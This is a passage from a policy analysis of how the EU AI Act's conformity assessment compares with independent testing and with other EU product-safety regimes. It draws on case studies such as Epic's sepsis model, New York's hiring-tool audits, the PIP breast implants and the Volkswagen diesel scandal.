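*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* comes closest to a trial run of internal control. In it, three researchers assessed the emotion recognition software behind an art installation called RIOT. Visitors stand in front of a screen while a webcam records their faces. The software classifies each expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film on the screen changes accordingly. The original software was no longer in active development, so the researchers rebuilt its model from published descriptions. They assessed this copy with the Fraunhofer catalogue, improved it and assessed it again.

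The original software's documentation dealt mainly with accuracy. The rebuilt model classified about 54% of its validation images correctly, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing among four emotions. The researchers noticed only when they examined its outputs more closely that it gave the emotion it ranked highest a probability of about 27%, barely above the 25% of an even split. They also could not check whether it worked equally well for different people, because the images came with no information about race, sex or age. When they estimated these characteristics with other software, they found that white faces were heavily over-represented.

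The low confidence may not be as serious a reliability problem as the researchers suggest. A model that is right 54% of the time but reports 27% confidence understates its accuracy, but an art installation may need only the top-ranked emotion. The fault would matter more in a product that used these probabilities to decide when to ask a human. The improved model was 68% accurate and reported 79% confidence, so it seems to overstate its accuracy.

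The second assessment depended heavily on the assessor's judgement, and a stricter assessor could have failed the improved model on the same test results. The model cleared the minimum accuracy of 60%, but its accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 and over. The researchers passed it anyway, because they could not find more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They also accepted a gap of almost eight percentage points between racial groups.

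This was one small system, and its developers assessed it themselves. For lack of time, they covered only reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions. They did not set up the quality management system or the post-market monitoring that the Act requires. Emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses in Annex III, so a company selling such software would also need a notified body to assess it, unless suitable standards appear.

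The original failure was a lack of tests. Documents alone had not revealed the problems, which supports critics of document-based assessment. But the researchers found the problems by testing their own product, as a diligent provider would under internal control.

### How consistently experts read a file

Even a complete file helps only if assessors can agree on whether it shows compliance. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 120 invented excerpts from technical documentation, because hardly any real files are public. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to invent high-risk systems for eight uses, including hiring, dismissal and credit scoring. The model then wrote excerpts about how each system addressed the requirements of one of five articles of the Act, on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The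 researchers steered it towards compliance in a third of the excerpts and towards a breach in the rest.

Six law students, law graduates and lawyers then rated the excerpts, with three people rating each one from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Marino and colleagues consider this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions.

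Much of the disagreement came from one habitually strict rater and one habitually lenient one. Without those two, agreement would have been 0.786. On average, the raters disagreed most about data quality and about accuracy and robustness, the requirements most closely related to testing. One excerpt on the risk management of a credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5, so if only one person had assessed it, the outcome would have depended on who that person was.

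Language models' scores came close to the experts' collective view. Marino and colleagues gave ten models the same excerpts and compared their scores with the median of the three experts' scores. The best match, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the median for 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3-mini tended to score too high, with 54% of its scores above the median and only 2% below it. All ten models are now outdated, so current ones may do better. Cheap and consistent automated reading could help authorities that have few staff, although Marino and colleagues warn that developers might tailor their documents to get higher scores from the model.

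But AIReg-Bench can't show whether a favourable file describes a system that works, because none of these systems exists. The researchers also asked the language model to write the breaches into the text, whereas a real company is unlikely to mention a test it never thought of running. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a file leaves out something important.

Evaluating the models would not resolve the disagreement among readers either. An evaluator could supply another accuracy figure for the credit-scoring system, but the readers might still disagree about whether it is "appropriate" under Article 15. Harmonised standards with clear limits would help more.

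### CE-marked products with unpublished evidence

Some AI products for medical imaging have a CE marking, though under medical device law rather than the AI Act. Their manufacturers must have clinical evidence but do not have to publish it, so researchers who want to know how well the products work have counted published studies. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 CE-marked AI products.

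Published evidence has since become more common. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, covered 173 products on the market in March 2023 and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 34% of them. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share without such evidence fell from 61% to 19%, so buyers of many of these products had to wait years for a published test.

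The evidence was also fairly weak. Of the 421 papers added since the first survey, 45% were independent of the vendor and 16% tested the product on new cases as they arose. Only 31% of the products had a published study of their effect on clinical decisions, patients or costs. These figures predate MASAI and PRAIM, two large studies of AI in breast cancer screening.

A more recent but narrower survey, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), covers software that finds and measures nodules in lung scans. It identified 16 CE-marked products on the market in January 2025 and found no published evidence for six. The other ten had 60 studies between them, of which 27 were independent of the vendor, four were prospective, and none measured patient outcomes. Ten of the 16 products were certified under the current Medical Device Regulation, in risk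 classes that require assessment by a notified body, but this outside assessment did not give hospitals access to the evidence.

These surveys document that test results are hidden. A missing publication does not prove that a product works badly or that its manufacturer never tested it. Independent model evaluation would not solve this problem if the evaluator's report stayed as confidential as the manufacturer's. Publishing the existing test reports would be cheaper, and hospitals might learn more from them.

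Hospitals can also run their own tests. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises them to check AI tools on local data, even tools with a CE marking, to see whether they perform as claimed. The AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy figures, which will make such checks easier, but someone still has to verify the figures.

### Developers' figures and independent tests

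The best evidence on that question concerns Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records to hospitals. It also sells them models that make predictions, such as which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic gives customers figures on how well the models perform. Hospitals and universities have since tested the models on their own patients.

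*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 such studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. It compared the results by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

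| Epic model | Epic's figure | Average in independent studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |

Epic's figures were far too high for some models and about right for others. Patel and colleagues single out the models for sepsis, end-of-life care and readmission, where the confidence intervals did not overlap. The gap for readmission is small, however, and the gap for missed appointments is larger, although Epic published no interval for that model. A hospital that read only Epic's figures could not have known which to trust.

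The sepsis model became well known through a 2021 test at the University of Michigan. According to Patel and colleagues, the model scored 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert level used in the test, it caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the other patients. About 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis, so the model would have caught 22 of them, missed 44 and raised around 160 false alarms.

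Epic had tested the model, but the tests were poor. Its sepsis figures came from only three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest two further reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, although doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. Epic had also measured success against outcome labels that did not follow clinical criteria for sepsis.

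A single independent test can also mislead. In one network of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. An outside laboratory could have confirmed Epic's claim by using data from one hospital where the model performed well.

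Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four American health systems that had each adjusted it beforehand. This time, Epic's figures were broadly accurate. The company had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the independent results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site.

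Hospitals could still learn little from the AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 about how useful the alerts would be. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those settings, only 13–26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The AUROCs also count each visit once, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score and looked only four hours ahead, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one true case. A provider could truthfully include any of these figures in its file.

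The study has limits. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded 10–30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Epic's figures for the new version came from a video call with two of its employees, so outsiders cannot examine the tests behind them.

A product can also stay in use after bad results. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan test.

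The first sepsis model is the strongest example for critics of paper assessment, because independent tests exposed errors that Epic's documents did not. But an Annex IV file might also have revealed them, since a competent assessor with Epic's full test reports could have questioned the choice of labels and the use of antibiotics as an input. The case also supports testing on independent data more than access to the model's parameters, because the hospitals ran the model on their own patients, through their own record systems, without needing to examine its parameters.

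### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City already requires independent tests of tools that rank job applicants. Under Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if they ensure that the tool has had a bias audit and give the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results. In the Act's terms, these duties fall on deployers, not providers.

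The audit compares how often a tool favours different groups. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. By an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply, though it may be sued under another law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the documents of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether this is the case. Some employers may have used no such tool, and others may have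 commissioned an audit but not published a bad result. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

The AI Act partly avoids this problem, because even providers that consider their Annex III systems exempt must register them. But a provider that wrongly believes its software falls outside Annex III altogether would be as hard to detect as a New York employer that discloses nothing.

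The audits that employers and vendors did publish were often poor. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected all 116 it could find up to November 2024. The law lets auditors use artificial test data if there are too few real applications, and 16% of the audit reports relied on such data. In some cases, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the results gave no information about the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

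Missing information was an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose that in the example above, another 20 applicants, all women, did not state their sex. If the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.67. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to 1. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary numbers, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

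A software company could avoid this gap by testing with the paired CVs discussed earlier, because the tester writes the applicants' characteristics into them. This test requires access to the tool but not to its language model's parameters. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and the auditors they hire usually lack direct access to the vendor's software and training data.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in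 the same audits.

Both groups read the same documents and neither tested a hiring tool, so more careful reading alone turned up many more problems. This suggests that a market surveillance authority with trained staff and clear procedures could achieve a lot with the technical documentation. But the Comptroller's auditors were looking for breaches of the audit rules, so their count does not show how many of the tools discriminate. The department has agreed to add interviews and demonstrations of the tools to its checks where appropriate.

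New York had poor tests, hidden results and weak enforcement. An independent evaluation of the underlying models would address only the poor tests, and only if the law specified suitable data. The city already required independent auditors, but some of them used random numbers.

### A study that would settle the question

None of these researchers took a random sample of self-assessed systems, tested each one and compared the results with its file. A market surveillance authority could do this once the rules for Annex III systems apply in December 2027. It could draw the sample from the EU database and request the files. It should buy the products under a cover identity, because a product may behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

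Two teams would then work separately. One would read only the files and predict which systems fall short. The other would test the finished systems without seeing the files, using new, realistic cases from several customers, because Epic's sepsis model performed so differently from one hospital to another. The simplest criterion would be whether each system achieves the accuracy its provider declares in the instructions. The testers could also look for failures the provider should have foreseen, such as giving parents lower scores, and judge them against limits set in advance.

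If 30 of 300 systems failed, the authority could estimate with 95% confidence that between 7% and 14% of all registered systems would fail the same tests. If the readers had picked out 25 of those 30 from the systems' files, without wrongly suspecting many others, assessment on paper would look fairly reliable. If they had picked out only five, the critics would be right that a good file is little evidence of how a system behaves. Testing all 300 systems would cost €7.5–12 million at €25,000–40,000 each, the price range of the cybersecurity certifications that the Commission cited in 2021.

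The sample would miss providers that never registered and older products that are exempt from assessment. To find out whether testing the models adds anything, the authority would also need a third team to evaluate the models separately, where suppliers allow it, and count how many of the 30 failures the team could have predicted.

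## What other product-safety regimes test

The EU has regulated the checking of other products for decades, and legislators choose from a wide range of assessment procedures product by product. Outsiders test cars before an authority approves them, which critics of internal control can cite as a precedent. Defenders can cite factory machines, many of which the manufacturer certifies alone.

### The assessment modules

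The European Union set out its standard conformity assessment procedures, called modules, in Decision No 768/2008/EC. They run from A to H, and some have variants such as H1. Legislators copy the modules they want into laws on products such as toys, lifts and gas appliances, and often let manufacturers choose between them. Modules A, B, H and H1 are the most useful for understanding the AI Act.

Under module A, internal production control, the manufacturer does everything itself. It writes a technical file with a risk analysis and test reports, ensures that production matches the file, affixes the CE marking and declares on its sole responsibility that the product complies. It must keep the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

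Under module B, type examination, a notified body examines the product's design in one of three ways:

- It examines a specimen of the complete product.
- It examines the technical file and specimens of critical parts.
- It examines only the technical file and supporting evidence, without a specimen.

In a type examination (module B), the notified body must test any specimen or have someone else test it. Without a specimen, it assesses only documents, although legislators can exclude this option for a particular sector. Module B covers only the design, so legislators combine it with a production module such as module C, in which the manufacturer alone ensures that each unit matches the approved type.

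Under Module H, full quality assurance, a notified body mainly audits the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing. The audit team must visit the premises and include someone with experience of the technology. It also reviews the technical file on one model from each product category, to check that the manufacturer can identify the legal requirements and carry out the necessary tests. The notified body then audits the manufacturer periodically, and may also visit without notice and test products.

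Module H1 adds a design examination to these audits. The notified body examines the documentation of the product's design and issues a certificate if the design complies. The evidence includes, where necessary, results of tests run by the manufacturer's laboratory or by another laboratory on the manufacturer's behalf. The rules on the design examination do not require the notified body to run any tests.

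| Procedure | Who assesses | Outside tests before sale | Outside checks of the quality system after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | Manufacturer | None | None |
| Annex VI of the AI Act | Provider | None | None |
| Module B | Notified body | Required if it examines a specimen | None, unless the production module adds them |
| Module H | Notified body | Not required | Periodic audits and optional unexpected visits |
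| Module H1 | Notified body | Not required | As in module H |
| Annex VII of the AI Act | Notified body | Only if the provider's tests do not satisfy it | Periodic audits |

Annex VI is slightly more demanding than module A. In both, the company relies on its own test reports and no outsider takes part. But the European Union's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) also requires the company to check its quality management system and its monitoring after sale, neither of which module A requires.

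Jacobs and colleagues note that Annex VII largely mirrors module H1. But the text in the European Commission's online copy, *Annex VII*, adds some provisions to the module and omits others. Its provisions on data access, the notified body's own tests and last-resort access to the model have no equivalent in module H1's design examination.

Annex VII is weaker in two other respects. It provides for periodic audits but does not mention unexpected visits. It also requires a review when the system changes, but does not expressly require one when new knowledge casts doubt on the approval. Module H1 requires the notified body to keep up with the state of the art and decide whether new knowledge casts doubt on an approved design. If researchers discovered a printed pattern that makes many face-matching networks confuse one person with another, a rule like the one in H1 would require the notified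 body that certified the stadium software to consider whether its approval still holds.

### When legislators allow self-assessment

Module A is common in EU product law. But the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, says legislators should reserve it for products of low complexity "that present a low risk for the public interest". It also says a module's complexity should be proportional to the product's risk, the complexity of its design and the nature of its production. The Commission cites the handbook in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification.

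The ranking tool does not fit this description well, because the AI Act classifies it as high-risk and a language model is not a simple design. Yet the tool's provider follows a procedure that differs from module A mainly in its checks of the quality management system and the monitoring plan.

For some riskier products, including toys, certain machines and some radio equipment, legislators let makers assess their own products under module A only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission explains that this condition ensures appropriate scrutiny where internal control alone would not be enough. The AI Act applies a similar condition to biometric systems but not to the ranking tool. The software company may therefore assess its own tool even though no standard on accuracy or bias exists, whereas a toymaker with no standard to apply would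 need a notified body.

Other EU product laws also allow unconditional self-assessment, however. A manufacturer of radio equipment may use module A for the safety of its product without applying harmonised standards. So may a manufacturer of machinery outside the special lists in the Machinery Regulation, even though such machines can cause serious injuries. Defenders are therefore right that the EU often lets manufacturers assess their own products. But legislators normally allow this for types of product they judge less risky, whereas the AI Act allows it for uses it lists as high-risk.

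### Which products get which module

Jacobs and colleagues examined how these procedures apply to products containing AI by tabulating which ones the sector laws in Section A of Annex I make available for each product category. Every module from A to H was available for at least some products. Module H1, the one most similar to Annex VII, was available only for lifts and cableways.

The procedure for a gas boiler can differ considerably from Annex VII. In one of the European Commission's examples, software that uses AI to make a boiler's combustion more efficient still counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. For boilers made in series, a notified body first carries out a type examination under module B. The manufacturer then chooses a production module. One option, C2, involves tests on samples taken at random intervals, while others involve quality audits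 or checks of the finished products.

Several modules, including B, C, F and G, require no audit of the quality management system. Before the Digital Omnibus, a notified body could therefore have approved an AI component without examining how the company handled later changes in the component's behaviour. Jacobs and colleagues criticised this omission.

In July 2026, the European Union closed this gap for products that go through third-party assessment. It added Annex VII's checks of the quality management system to the sector's own procedure. The boiler manufacturer can include the AI-related procedures in its existing quality system instead of running a second one.

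The amendment also supports Jacobs and colleagues' view that AI in a toy can be high-risk even if the toymaker can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. Read literally, the original Act might not have treated such AI as high-risk, but they argued that this reading would make another part of Article 43 pointless. Under the amended article, high-risk classification does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, which makes sense only if products that allow this choice can be high-risk.

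Custom-made medical devices are made to a written prescription for one particular patient. The Medical Devices Regulation exempts them from third-party assessment, except for implants in class III, the highest risk class. Article 6(1) of the AI Act covers only products that require such an assessment, so that article does not classify AI in most custom-made devices as high-risk. The manufacturer then avoids the Act's requirements on data, testing and human oversight as well as the outside check.

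Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs diagnoses or treatment where a wrong decision could kill the patient. They call for an urgent correction, but the Digital Omnibus contains no rule on custom-made devices and keeps the condition that causes the problem. The gap may be small today, because diagnostic software sold as the same product to many hospitals is not legally custom-made, even if it adjusts its output to each patient. The gap would grow if doctors began prescribing software written for individual patients.

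### Machinery: the manufacturer's choice of module

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires third-party assessment for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This includes a camera system that stops an industrial robot when it detects a person nearby, if the system keeps learning.

The manufacturer can choose a type examination followed by module C, a test of the individual machine under module G, or quality assurance under module H. Module G has the strictest testing requirements, because a notified body must carry out the tests in the relevant standard or equivalent tests, and must decide which tests are suitable if no standard exists. Under module H, the notified body does not have to test the robot. Two manufacturers could therefore sell similar robots with the same kind of AI after very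 different outside checks.

Jacobs and colleagues point out that the rule covers only self-evolving systems. A camera system that stops learning before sale may fall outside it, even though its errors could be just as dangerous. Most of the other sector laws they examined have no comparable rule for AI.

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so the Machinery Regulation now has to supply the AI requirements itself. The European Union requires the Commission's additions to that regulation to reflect the AI Act's rules on testing, data, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

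However, the amendment does not transfer the notified body's powers under Annex VII, so a body that examines the robot must rely on the machinery modules. The move can therefore keep the substance of the AI Act's requirements but leave assessors with weaker means of checking them.

### Medical devices: clinical evidence and notified bodies

The Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can assess most class I devices themselves, but a notified body must take part in assessing devices in the higher classes. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and is class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

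The manufacturer of a class III device can choose either an assessment of its quality system and technical documentation, which resembles module H1, or a type examination combined with checks of the finished products. Either way, it must support its claims with clinical evidence, which the notified body judges without running its own clinical studies. Medical device law demands much more evidence than module A does, but leaves the manufacturer to produce most of it. The surveys of imaging software found that hospitals often cannot read that evidence.

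Medical device manufacturers must collect data on their devices after sale, report serious incidents and correct faults. Medical devices remain in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I after the Digital Omnibus, but the European Commission's (2025) proposal to revise medical device law would move them to Section B, as happened with machinery.

### Road vehicles: approval by a public authority

A carmaker must get a national authority's approval for a new model. The authority relies on designated laboratories, called technical services, to test vehicles and components or supervise tests at the carmaker's own facilities. Once the authority approves the type, the carmaker must ensure that each car it builds matches that type.

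Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, assessors of fully automated vehicles examine the driving system's safety concept, audit how the manufacturer manages safety, test the vehicle physically, and check whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible. Simulations can cover rare situations that would be hard to stage often enough on a test track, such as a child running out from behind a bus in heavy rain. After approval, the manufacturer must report on safety in service.

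Vehicle checks continue after sale. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 requires each member state to test at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 new registrations, and never fewer than five. The AI Act sets no minimum number of such tests for AI systems.

Vehicles have always been in Section B, but future vehicle rules must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. The Digital Omnibus added Article 60a, which lets member states allow road trials of AI in such products before approval. The manufacturer and the authority must first agree on a testing plan.

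### Civil aviation: oversight throughout a product's life

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies the design of aircraft and many of their parts. The manufacturer carries out most of the tests and analyses to show that the design is safe. EASA decides which of them to examine closely or witness, depending on how new, complex and critical the design is. It also helps plan the evidence and can demand more before it issues a certificate.

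Airlines and manufacturers must report safety problems after an aircraft enters service. EASA can then issue binding orders to inspect or modify every aircraft of the affected type, even after a single incident.

The Digital Omnibus amends seven articles of EU aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components take the AI Act's requirements into account. Under its recitals, this must not interfere with aviation's existing assessment methods and authorities. An AI safety component in an aircraft will therefore have to meet requirements similar to those for the ranking tool, but a public authority will check that it does.

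| Product | Outside examination before sale | Who decides | Checks after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery with self-evolving AI safety functions | A design and normally a specimen, an individual machine, or the quality system; the manufacturer chooses | Notified body | National authorities can test products; AI requirements on monitoring due by August 2028 |
| Medical devices in class IIa or higher | Quality system, technical documentation and clinical evidence, or a specimen under type examination | Notified body | Incident reports, audits and tests of samples |
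| Road vehicles | Tests of vehicles and components | Public approval authority | A minimum number of tests each year; recalls |
| Aircraft | The design, including tests that EASA selects for scrutiny | EASA | Incident reports and binding safety orders |
| CV-ranking tool | None | Provider | National authorities can test tools, with no minimum number |

### The PIP breast implants: audits without product tests

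TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that audited the breast implant maker PIP, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone in its implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the discovery, according to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland. Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, reports that she claimed €40,000 and argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone.

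In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case, C-219/15, that the medical devices directive then in force did not generally oblige notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, adds that notified bodies had discretion in how they worked but had to act with due diligence.

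The Court also confirmed that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients. But the Court left national courts to decide whether a patient could claim damages from a notified body (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). The judgment interpreted only the directive on medical devices, but the EU uses notified bodies in many other sectors, so Verbruggen and van Leeuwen discuss its consequences for private certification across EU law in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*.

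The ruling exposes a weakness in requiring further checks only when there is evidence of a problem. A notified body that looks only at the files a company prepares for it may never see that evidence. Schmitt's argument about the invoices also makes the contrast between document checks and tests less clear, because better document checks might have exposed PIP if the auditors had looked at records the company had not written for them.

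An outside test would have helped only if the testers had chosen the implants themselves. PIP could have submitted an implant with approved silicone for a type examination and kept selling implants filled with the cheaper material. If half of a company's implants contain the wrong silicone, testing five chosen at random will find at least one with the wrong silicone 97% of the time.

The EU's current medical device regulation requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples from production or from the market. Annex VII of the AI Act makes such tests optional.

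An AI provider could make a similar substitution more easily than PIP did. Suppose a company gets its stadium software approved, then replaces the face-matching network on its server with a cheaper one. The interface looks the same, and the certified file still describes the original network. An auditor who reads only that file would miss the switch, but someone who runs a fixed set of photographs through the live software might notice that the results have changed.

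### The diesel scandal: tests that the cars could recognise

Regulators did test Volkswagen's diesel cars. In the EU's official emissions test at the time, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. Volkswagen installed software that detected such tests and switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the same cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. The company sold about 11 million cars with this software worldwide.

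Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the deception by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on American roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit on the road, although both met it in the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015.

The EU then added road tests to its approval procedure. New types of car have had to pass them since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019. Traffic, weather and driving style vary within set limits, so software cannot detect a test simply by recognising one known pattern. The EU at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car, and has since tightened this allowance.

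It also required carmakers to document the software strategies that change how emissions controls work. Regulators responded to the test's failure by requiring better documents as well as better tests. If a road test shows that a car pollutes too much, an honest description of its software can explain why. The description can also suggest which conditions to test.

The PIP case supports critics who want outsiders to examine the product as well as the company's procedures. The diesel case suggests that not just any outside test would be enough. If a standard for ranking tools published 500 pairs of CVs, a provider could adjust its tool, without any hidden software, until it scored those pairs equally but still penalised parental leave in new ones. A useful test would need new CVs, and the tester would have to submit them as an ordinary employer would.

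### Is the Act weaker than other product law?

The Act's rules for the ranking tool resemble the lighter end of EU product law. Annex VI is somewhat stricter than module A, and the EU lets manufacturers of many other products assess themselves. The Act is unusual in allowing unconditional self-assessment for a system that it labels high-risk and that uses complex technology for which important standards are missing. A legislator who followed the Blue Guide's advice would probably require assessment by a notified body, or at least full use of harmonised standards.

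The procedure for the stadium software is closer to the middle of the range. The software can still pass without an outside test, whereas type examination with a specimen requires one, and vehicle approval is stricter still. Critics who compare the AI Act with car or aircraft approval and defenders who compare it with ordinary machinery are drawing on the most and least demanding ends of EU product law.

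Testing under these regimes normally covers the whole product, not just its components. Vehicle authorities test some components separately but also test the complete car, and clinical evidence for a medical device concerns the device in its intended use. Other product law therefore supports outside tests of finished AI systems more clearly than it supports separate tests of their models.

### Where the comparison fails

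Product assessment works best when a product stays the same after approval. Gas boilers of one type may vary slightly, so testers need samples from production. Customers of the ranking tool may all use identical copies, so one copy can represent them all, but the supplier can replace the tool's language model overnight. The tool may also receive any CV for any job, a far wider range of inputs than the temperatures and gas pressures a boiler has to handle.

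Other regimes have started to regulate software changes. UN Regulation No 156, which applies to cars in the EU, requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates. They must check whether an update affects an approved characteristic and, if it does, obtain a new or extended approval before installing it. The AI Act's rule on substantial modifications is similar. However, a carmaker usually controls when its cars receive an update, while the maker of a ranking tool may depend on another company's release schedule.

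Harm to rights is also much harder to observe than physical injury. Investigators can compare one car crash with others, but an unfairly rejected application rarely stands out. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, but someone has to detect a breach before it can be reported.

Suppose a tool invites 12% of applicants without children and 10% of equally qualified parents. An investigator would need data on about 3,800 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. An employer with several hundred applicants could not reliably detect it. But if the cause is a fixed deduction of two points for parental leave, a tester could see the deduction in the first few pairs of CVs that differ only in whether they mention the leave.

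Light checks before sale are easier to defend if accidents soon reveal the faults the checks missed. Authorities get much less of this feedback about recruitment software, which weakens the comparison with self-assessed machinery. An outside test before sale could therefore be more useful for a tool that ranks applicants than for many machines, even though a faulty machine can do far greater harm to one person.

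## What testing a model reveals about the system built on it

Regulators who approve cars and boilers usually test the finished product. Critics of the AI Act also want an independent test of the model. An evaluator would test the language model in the ranking tool by sending it CVs directly, with the evaluator's own instructions, and recording the scores it returns. To test the system, the evaluator would upload the same CVs to the finished tool, as an employer would.

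Testing a model can expose faults that are not documented, and the same test can be used for every product that uses the model. How well the test predicts a product's behaviour depends on what the rest of the product does with the model's output.

### Faults that a file can miss

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) measured how consistently AI models rated CVs. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, one model scored 0.29 and another 0.08. A model that rates CVs almost at random treats men and women alike on average. A provider that tested only for bias could therefore report a good result for a tool that can hardly tell applicants apart.

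Tests can also reveal a bias that the provider did not think to look for. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten language models a job vacancy and two candidate profiles, and asked which candidate to interview. They changed only the name and graduation year on one profile to suggest a different sex, race or age. All ten models were less likely to choose candidates over 45 than candidates under 35 with the same profile, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

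The researchers also had earlier versions of the same models, so they could look for the cause. On average, the disadvantage for older candidates grew by 3.6 points during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. An employer that tested only the finished tool might find the bias but couldn't trace it to a stage of training.

Small changes to a model's input can also affect how biased its output is. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs that still contained subtle cues to an applicant's background, such as the languages they spoke. The amount of bias depended heavily on how the researchers set the task. Asking the models to give reasons tended to increase bias, though not in every model. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted how it would perform, so a software company cannot infer that a new model is fair from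 its experience with a related one.

### One model, many products

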